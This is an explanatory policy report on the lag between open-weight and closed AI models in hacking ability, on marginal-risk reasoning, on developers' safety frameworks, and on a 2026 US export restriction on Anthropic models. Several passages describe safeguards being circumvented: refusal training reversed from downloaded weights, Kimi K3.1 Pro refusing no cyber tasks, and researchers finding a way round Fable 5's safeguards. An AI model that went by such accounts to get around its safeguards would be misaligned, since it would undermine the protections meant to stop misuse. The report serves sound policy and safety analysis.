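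The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when the frontier is moving faster. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon 55% as long as the frontier's, and a model seven months behind has one 36% as long.

### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

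The low end of the July estimate, four months, comes from narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The high end, just under seven months, comes from AISI's cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

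Clark suspects that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. The range results fit that view, including V4 Pro's failure to match Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and already behind the frontier, so V4 Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on that range, which is outside AISI's headline estimate. GLM-5.2 had overtaken it by July, so the estimate still holds for the best open-weight model of the time.

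AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its tools to get the most out of them.

Earlier US results are consistent with the longer lag in 2025. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released the month before. It solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench and 40% of Cybench. Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older, scored 66.7% and 46.9%.

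### What the open-weight models cost to run

The AI Security Institute compared costs using the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One range attempt of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 |

AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as the open-weight GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as the open-weight V4 Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies' servers, so actual costs may differ.

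V4 Pro's cost advantage looks much smaller beside a cheap closed model. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar overall ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Both models scored 32% on CAISI's capture-the-flag benchmark. Much of the saving AISI found therefore comes from comparing V4 Pro with an expensive flagship model. An attacker who doesn't need the flagship's extra ability could also save money with a small closed model, but would have to get past its safeguards.

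### Why CAISI found a lag of eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind leading US models, close to the level of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Both institutes tested the same model, so the difference between their estimates comes from their methods.

The most important difference is what they measured. Hacking makes up only a fifth of CAISI's overall score, and V4 Pro's position varied a lot between the five fields. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but on PortBench, a private software engineering test, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The overall lag may therefore differ from the lag in any one field.

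The institutes used different tasks even to test hacking. On CAISI's capture-the-flag benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the challenges, so it is less certain than the others.

The choice of comparison model may explain some of the remaining difference between the two institutes. According to Clark, AISI's chart of narrow tasks puts V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Its lag is five months if measured from Opus 4.5 and eight if measured from GPT-5. The institutes may therefore disagree less about V4 Pro's hacking ability than their headlines suggest.

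| Open-weight model | Test | Comparison model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI ranges | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| V4 Pro (April 2026) | AISI narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |

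A lag of eight months can correspond to a gap of 460 points on CAISI's scale. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high.

A third estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, covers hacking alone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range.

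### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own services on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, but they ran only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted it.

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model they had tested, but it was far behind the leading US models:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
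|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The exact scores for Kimi K3 and the US models come from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The gap was widest at the top level of ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. A lag can't be calculated from a score of zero, because every weaker model also scores zero. Even GPT-5.5 scored zero in Lee and Brumley's standard set-up.

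Results on The Last Ones do allow an estimate. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Claude Mythos Preview in April, which puts it between three and five months behind those two models. It also completed the range in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten, so Kimi K3 may not have matched its reliability.

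Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same strengths and weaknesses. Over long sessions, Kimi K3 kept track of its attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of unknown flaws in real products, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

Kimi K3 was therefore much closer to the frontier at working through a weakly defended network than at writing advanced exploits. A single figure for its lag would hide this difference, whether or not distillation is the reason for it.

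### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models, but the lag stayed about the same. The company released it through its apps and programming interface on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more *post-training*, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The weights were available for download by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

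On 8 December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it.

The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The attack has 23 steps and starts inside the network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

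The Doing Life Advanced range is harder. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it starts the model outside the network, with no passwords and only a deliberately vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts on the third range, Zero Energy.

Ten attempts per model on Doing Life are too few to show that the models are equal. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times and Mythos 5 twice, so Kimi's true success rate could be about 25 percentage points lower than Mythos 5's or more than 40 points higher. Their similar average step counts make a very large difference less likely. Both models also failed Zero Energy, but that adds little evidence about how they compare.

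Mythos 5 came out in June, and Faisal puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's release about four and a half months later. The lag is about five months if we count to the publication of Kimi's weights. The later date matters more for misuse, because Moonshot could still monitor and block users until the weights were published.

The lag also depends on which model is used for comparison. Epoch AI noted that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new cyber ranges, the lag starts on 7 April and is about six and a half months to the release, or seven to the publication of the weights. All of these figures fall within the range AISI gave in July, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

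Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If three in ten attempts succeed and failures cost the same as successes, the average is about $140 per success. Failures may cost more, since they can continue until they reach the budget of 200 million tokens.

### What publishing the weights removes

A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls or supervises, and most safeguards depend on this. The developer can screen requests, monitor accounts, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone finds a jailbreak, limit a risky feature to vetted users, or withdraw the model.

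An open-weight developer can still do these things on its own service. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't see how it is used, and can share copies. Deleting the original download would not affect those copies. If testers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous version will keep it.

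Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so it stays in the downloaded model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. They may not need to, since Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

Clark observes that most AI policy assumes governments can intervene through a small number of companies, and that releasing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 breaks this assumption. Governments can still act before the weights are released. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

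#### Removing skills before release

A developer can also try to leave dangerous skills out of the model. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Removing it roughly halved the odds of solving a task, from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1.

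The cuts did not keep the skill out of open-weight models. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the test, and its successor was far better at exploits even after the cuts. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the best free model for this work could download that one.

#### The hardware barrier

Kimi K3.1 Pro is expensive to run because it is so large. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits. A good home graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. A typical criminal would therefore have to rent powerful servers or pay a company that hosts the model. Such a company could monitor its customers, but the attacker can choose one that doesn't. The barrier is much lower for a state or a well-funded gang.

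### Do past lags predict future ones?

The December result is a test of the AI Security Institute's July estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. Counting from Mythos 5's release, that lag implied an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in October. The institute had warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On network attacks, open-weight models did repeat it, about as quickly as before.

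That is one successful prediction about one kind of test. AISI's December comparison did not include exploit development, which had been Kimi K3's greatest weakness. Moonshot's figures suggest rapid progress there, but they come from a different test, so they do not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can match Mythos Preview's ExploitBench results.

A model's lag in general ability doesn't reliably indicate its lag in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in general ability, about a month and a half less than its lag on AISI's ranges. V4 Pro, by contrast, lagged further in general ability than on AISI's narrow hacking tasks.

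Saturated benchmarks can also make the lag seem to disappear, because open-weight models' scores keep rising after closed models have reached the maximum. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so it is a mistake to use a single set to compare models from different years. By July, The Last Ones had already become less useful for comparing open and closed models, because four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had all completed it. Zero Energy still shows a gap, as the best closed models always succeed and Kimi K3.1 Pro always fails.

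The lag could shorten if more developers improve existing models through further training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro between July and October. This produced large gains and is usually quicker than building a new model. The lag could lengthen if Chinese companies struggle to get advanced chips, if closed developers share their best models with too few people for rivals to learn from the outputs, or if a developer decides that its next model is too dangerous to publish. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material suggests that at least one open-weight company considers this risk, although it still published the weights.

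OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between March and June 2027. This agrees with the NCSC's expectation that open-weight models will probably reach the capabilities of today's closed frontier models during 2027. The estimate is less certain than the one for Mythos 5, because Kimi K3.1 Pro never completed Zero Energy and no one has published a measure of how close it came.

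## What is marginal risk, and how does it depend on the other models available?

Attackers who lose access to one model may be able to use a rival company's model or download an open-weight one. The harm that a model adds therefore depends on what else they can use. A model's *marginal risk* is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it, all else staying the same. If H(S) is the expected harm when attackers can choose from a set of models S, the marginal risk of another model, M, is:

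R(M) = H(S with M added) − H(S)

Expected harm is the damage from each possible attack multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible attacks. "All else" covers the other models, older hacking tools and the state of defences. A rival's new release can therefore change M's marginal risk even if M stays the same. Marginal risk can be negative if M helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers cause.

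### From open models to policy

Other industries used marginal risk before AI companies did. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of European transport, where a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art.

In AI, the idea became prominent through a dispute about open-weight models. Critics had pointed to harmful things that people could do with these models, often without asking whether people could already do them with a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for working out what the open models added:

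1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Assess how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

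*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that researchers had recommended thinking in terms of marginal risk in an earlier policy brief. The same researchers checked seven studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The missing steps did not make those six studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

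In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first. No malicious user was known to have succeeded at this with an open model. They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Attackers now run automated attack frameworks on cheap open models, so the conclusion is out of date, although the six steps still work.

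In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them. In its analysis, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
- It is greater for powerful general-purpose models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
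- It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

NTIA acknowledged a problem with the condition about future releases. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify a restriction may arrive only after the release. NTIA's report called marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify, even with perfect predictions of a model's performance, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

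Later work has focused on the choice of baseline, meaning the situation without the model. Chen and Alaga's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates two kinds. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the riskiest models already available. Chen and Alaga found that developers did not consistently say which one they used.

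The choice of baseline determines what a government can learn from the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. It estimates the harm from several kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage, first without AI and then with every attacker making full use of it. The difference is the risk that AI as a whole adds, which may be far larger than the risk that any one model adds.

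### An invented example

Suppose that attackers can use two models, M and N. All the figures below are invented.

| Models available | Successful attacks a month |
|---|---|
| M and N | 12 |
| N only | 11 |
| M only | 12 |
| Neither | 4 |

Four attacks succeed without either model because the attackers have other tools. Of the other eight, seven can be carried out with either model and one requires M. If the government removes M, those seven go ahead with N, so the removal prevents one attack. Removing only N prevents none, because all eight can still be carried out with M, and removing both models prevents all eight.

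The reductions from removing only M and from removing only N add up to one attack a month, but removing both prevents eight. An official who tested each restriction separately could conclude that neither was worthwhile and miss the benefit of imposing both.

Removing M prevents one attack a month if N is still available, and eight if N has already gone. These figures are M's marginal risk against a post-AI baseline that includes N and against a baseline with neither model, respectively. Both are correct, but an official who can restrict only M, and expects N to stay, should use the lower one. An official deciding whether to regulate the whole industry needs to know that the two models together add eight attacks a month.

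One method of dividing the eight attacks between M and N, which economists call the *Shapley value*, averages each model's effect over every order in which the models could be removed. M's share is (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 attacks and N's is (0 + 7) / 2 = 3.5. This may be a fair way to divide the blame, but it doesn't predict the effect of restricting either model.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because the other four gave no protection either. Some courts would still hold every company liable, even though none could have prevented the illness alone.

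The separate effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. This happens when attackers gain more from using two models together than the sum of what they gain from each alone, for example because one is good at moving through networks and the other at writing exploits. If four attacks succeed with neither model, six with only M available, six with only N, and 12 with both, then removing either model prevents six attacks. The separate effects add up to 12, but removing both models prevents only eight.

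### When the substitute is worse

In the original example, N is an almost perfect substitute for M. The table shows how the effect of removing M changes if N is a worse substitute. M is the same in every row, and 12 attacks succeed whenever it is available.

| Version of N | Attacks with N only | Attacks prevented by removing M |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 1 |
| Stronger safeguards | 7 | 5 |
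| Higher price | 9 | 3 |
| Weaker at the hardest tasks | 11 | 1, the most damaging |

If N has stronger safeguards, only three of the eight attacks that need a model still succeed without M, so M's marginal risk rises from one attack a month to five. It would fall again if someone published a jailbreak for N.

A higher price mainly affects attackers who go after many small targets. Suppose six of the eight attacks are on small firms and two are on large companies. If N is expensive, three of the attacks on small firms may no longer be worth the cost, while the attacks on large companies continue. Removing M would then prevent three of the eight attacks.

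If N is weaker than M only at the hardest tasks, removing M may greatly reduce the harm while hardly changing the number of attacks. Suppose 11 of 12 attacks cause £100,000 of damage each and the hardest causes £20 million. Removing M prevents only the hardest attack, but that avoids about 95% of the damage, so counting attacks would greatly understate the benefit of the restriction.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute amount because percentages can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

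### "Others offer the same"

The main argument against restricting a single model is that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Set out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Another model can do the same harmful work as well as the restricted one.
2. Attackers can get it to do that work at a similar cost and despite its safeguards.
3. Attackers who lose the restricted model will switch to the other one.
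4. The other model will stay available, with the same safeguards, whatever happens to the restricted one.
5. Therefore, restricting one model does not reduce harm.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but rival models are rarely equal at everything. In 2026 they came close on some tests and were far apart on others, especially exploit writing, so an attacker who switches models may lose some capability. One reply is that most attacks don't need the best model. In the incidents that the NCSC described in November, attackers used familiar weaknesses and often cheap models. This reply is convincing for ordinary crime, but weaker if a few very difficult attacks cause most of the harm, as in the example with the £20 million attack.

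Some attackers will not switch models even if an equally good one is available. Williams and colleagues discuss this for companies that weaken their safeguards because a rival's are weak, but the same points apply to restrictions. Criminals may not know which model would help them most and may stay with a well-known but less capable one. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may also require hardware and technical work.

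Williams and colleagues, by contrast, think that switching is probably easy in most cases. Attackers can see from published test results which models are good at hacking, and skilled attackers are the most likely to follow those results. Those who fail to switch will therefore tend to be less skilled and each do less damage, though there may be many of them. A restriction could reduce the number of attacks but have little effect on the most dangerous groups.

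The argument also assumes that the other model will stay as it is. This is reasonable when a government has no power over the other developer, for instance because that developer is in another country. It is much less reasonable when the government could restrict both models, or when the other developer might copy the first developer's decision. In those cases, the argument shows only that restricting one model alone would achieve little, which may be a reason to restrict both.

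NTIA favoured open models, but it wrote that considering marginal risk did not make it wise to release an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems existed. The marginal-risk argument is also sometimes wrongly taken to mean that such releases are acceptable.

### The rising baseline

The argument causes more problems when every developer uses it. In the invented example, M's developer can say that attackers would do almost as much harm with N if M were unavailable, and N's developer can say that they would do just as much with M if N were unavailable. Both are right about their own model, but if neither restricts it, the eight attacks continue.

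The same reasoning can also raise the total risk over time. Suppose each new model may add up to 5% to the risk from the models already available, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each increase looks small, but if every release adds the full 5%, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases and 165% higher after 20 (1.05¹⁰ and 1.05²⁰). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one careless developer leads the others to weaken their safeguards at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that developers might also count models they expect competitors to release, in which case each may be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

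*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. Its main concern is open-weight developers who compare each release with their own previous one, because they can't reverse a mistake.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the concept an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison works well for accidents but less well for hacking. If two laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of starting a pandemic, the combined chance is 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds almost its full 1%. But if attackers can use two models interchangeably, having both available may add hardly more risk than having one. The argument that a model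 adds little risk because others offer the same capabilities is therefore stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents, which increase with the number of risky systems and people using them.

A developer can reply that holding back alone would be damaging and achieve little, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues. If one company paused to improve safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is coherent, but any competitor can make it too, including one that overestimates how careful it is.

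Using both baselines would make the problem easier to see, because a post-AI baseline measures what a single decision changes and a fixed one measures how far the total risk has risen. Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. Chen and Alaga also recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers could not identify that point by comparing their models with rivals' models.

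### What developers' policies say about rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous abilities. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published one, and at least six of them took competitors' models into account in some way, according to Williams and colleagues.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model rated "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model rated "High" or "Critical" without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

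The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits a race to the bottom. If OpenAI's safeguards are at level 10 on some scale and a rival's are at level 5, OpenAI could go down to 6, which would give up most of its lead, but not to 5 or below. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, and used it in September to rate Astra "Critical". By then OpenAI was already preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

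The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

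The version in force from July 2026 sets conditions for relying on marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because others pose the same risk, it must publish its reasoning. The reasoning must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its mission, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

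Under other clauses, comparison with competitors can raise the standard Anthropic must meet. For models that can largely automate AI research, Anthropic will delay development if necessary to match competitors with strong safety measures. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. These promises give little direct guidance on hacking, which has no row of its own in the policy's table of danger thresholds.

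Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, which also published Williams and colleagues' work, says that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

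Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applies the comparison to security, meaning how well the company protects a model's weights from theft. The company may lower a model's level of security if other publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker protection. The framework also says that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment and for giving no method for weighing risks.

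The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include these three companies, has not set a common rule on whether to count rivals' models. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises testing whether a model does certain jobs, such as finding a zero-day or attacking a hardened target, "significantly better than other available baseline resources", but does not specify whether those resources include competitors' models. It also notes that companies have not agreed on what counts as a significant improvement. Amazon's threshold covers only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which could include competitors' models.

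Meta's framework of February 2025 has the strictest test of this kind. A model reaches the framework's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. In the invented example, N would count as harmless under this test and M as responsible for one attack a month, although the two models together make eight possible.

All these clauses require a company to judge a competitor's model from outside. The company has to decide whether the model is dangerous enough for the clause to apply, whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and whether relaxing its own would increase the total risk. Public test results help show what the model can do. Safeguards are harder to compare because companies keep many details secret, and a company under commercial pressure may underestimate a rival's safeguards. AI developers can decide for themselves to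 relax safeguards because of a competitor, whereas Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### One rule for every developer

In the invented example, restricting M and N together prevents eight attacks a month instead of one, which suggests that a government should restrict both. Under a common rule, attackers cannot switch from one model to the other. The rule also removes the main commercial reason for weakening safeguards, because no developer can gain customers by doing so.

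The rule could require good safeguards on both models instead of withdrawing them, so that defenders could still use the models for ordinary work. Suppose the safeguards would block four of the eight attacks that need a model. If only M has them, most of the blocked attackers can switch to N. If both models have them and block the same attackers, four fewer attacks succeed.

Restricting one developer has other advantages. A government can do it faster, as the US government did in June 2026, without needing every company to agree on a standard. It can also work well when one model is far ahead. If N did not exist, removing M would prevent all eight attacks. The case for it is therefore strongest just after a large advance and weakens as competitors catch up.

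Restricting one model while similar ones remain available can be unfair as well as ineffective. NTIA used marginal risk partly to avoid setting stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The same concern applies when a government restricts one closed model but not a similar one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for common rules. Anthropic recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough, and that countries coordinate their standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to require developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also proposes that the leading developers and governments jointly slow progress where safety needs time to catch up. Both companies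 have a commercial interest in rules that bind their competitors, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

#### The limit set by open-weight models

A common rule can't remove a model that people have already downloaded. Add an open-weight model, O, to the example, and suppose that ten attacks a month succeed with O alone. Removing M and N then prevents two attacks a month instead of eight. If O is weaker and only six attacks succeed with it, removing M and N prevents six. A rule for closed models therefore becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the government track how long it takes for an ability in leading closed models to appear in open ones, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

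O also strengthens the argument that other models offer the same capabilities, because its developer can't withdraw it even if every government agrees that it should be withdrawn. Developers of closed models can use this argument to justify protecting them less. Williams and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company consider comparable open models when deciding how well to secure its weights. This makes some sense, since thieves gain little by stealing a model if they can download an equally good one. Williams and colleagues find the code less clear about whether the comparison can also justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

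A rule could still cover open-weight models before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for any open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones. It says a model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But it also says that comparing models on the day of release is not enough, because users can later train the model further and weaken its protections.

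To work, such a rule has to apply in the countries where the developers are based. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so a US or British rule would not stop their release. A rule for companies that host models could affect more attackers, since most criminals have to rent servers to run the largest models. It would not affect a state with its own data centre, or a criminal who rents from a host in a country without the rule.

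## What happened when the US government restricted one developer's models?

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, while competitors' existing models stayed on sale. The restriction lasted 18 days. Most of the public evidence about it comes from Anthropic or from officials in dispute with the company, many of whom spoke anonymously.

### The order and its reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders.

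On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

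The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

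On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

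#### An unusual use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists two legal grounds. One is a power to put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

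According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or counted remote use of a model as an export. Its published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote access to cloud software as outside the rules, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to regulate such access. By 30 June a customer with employees in Canada had sued to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

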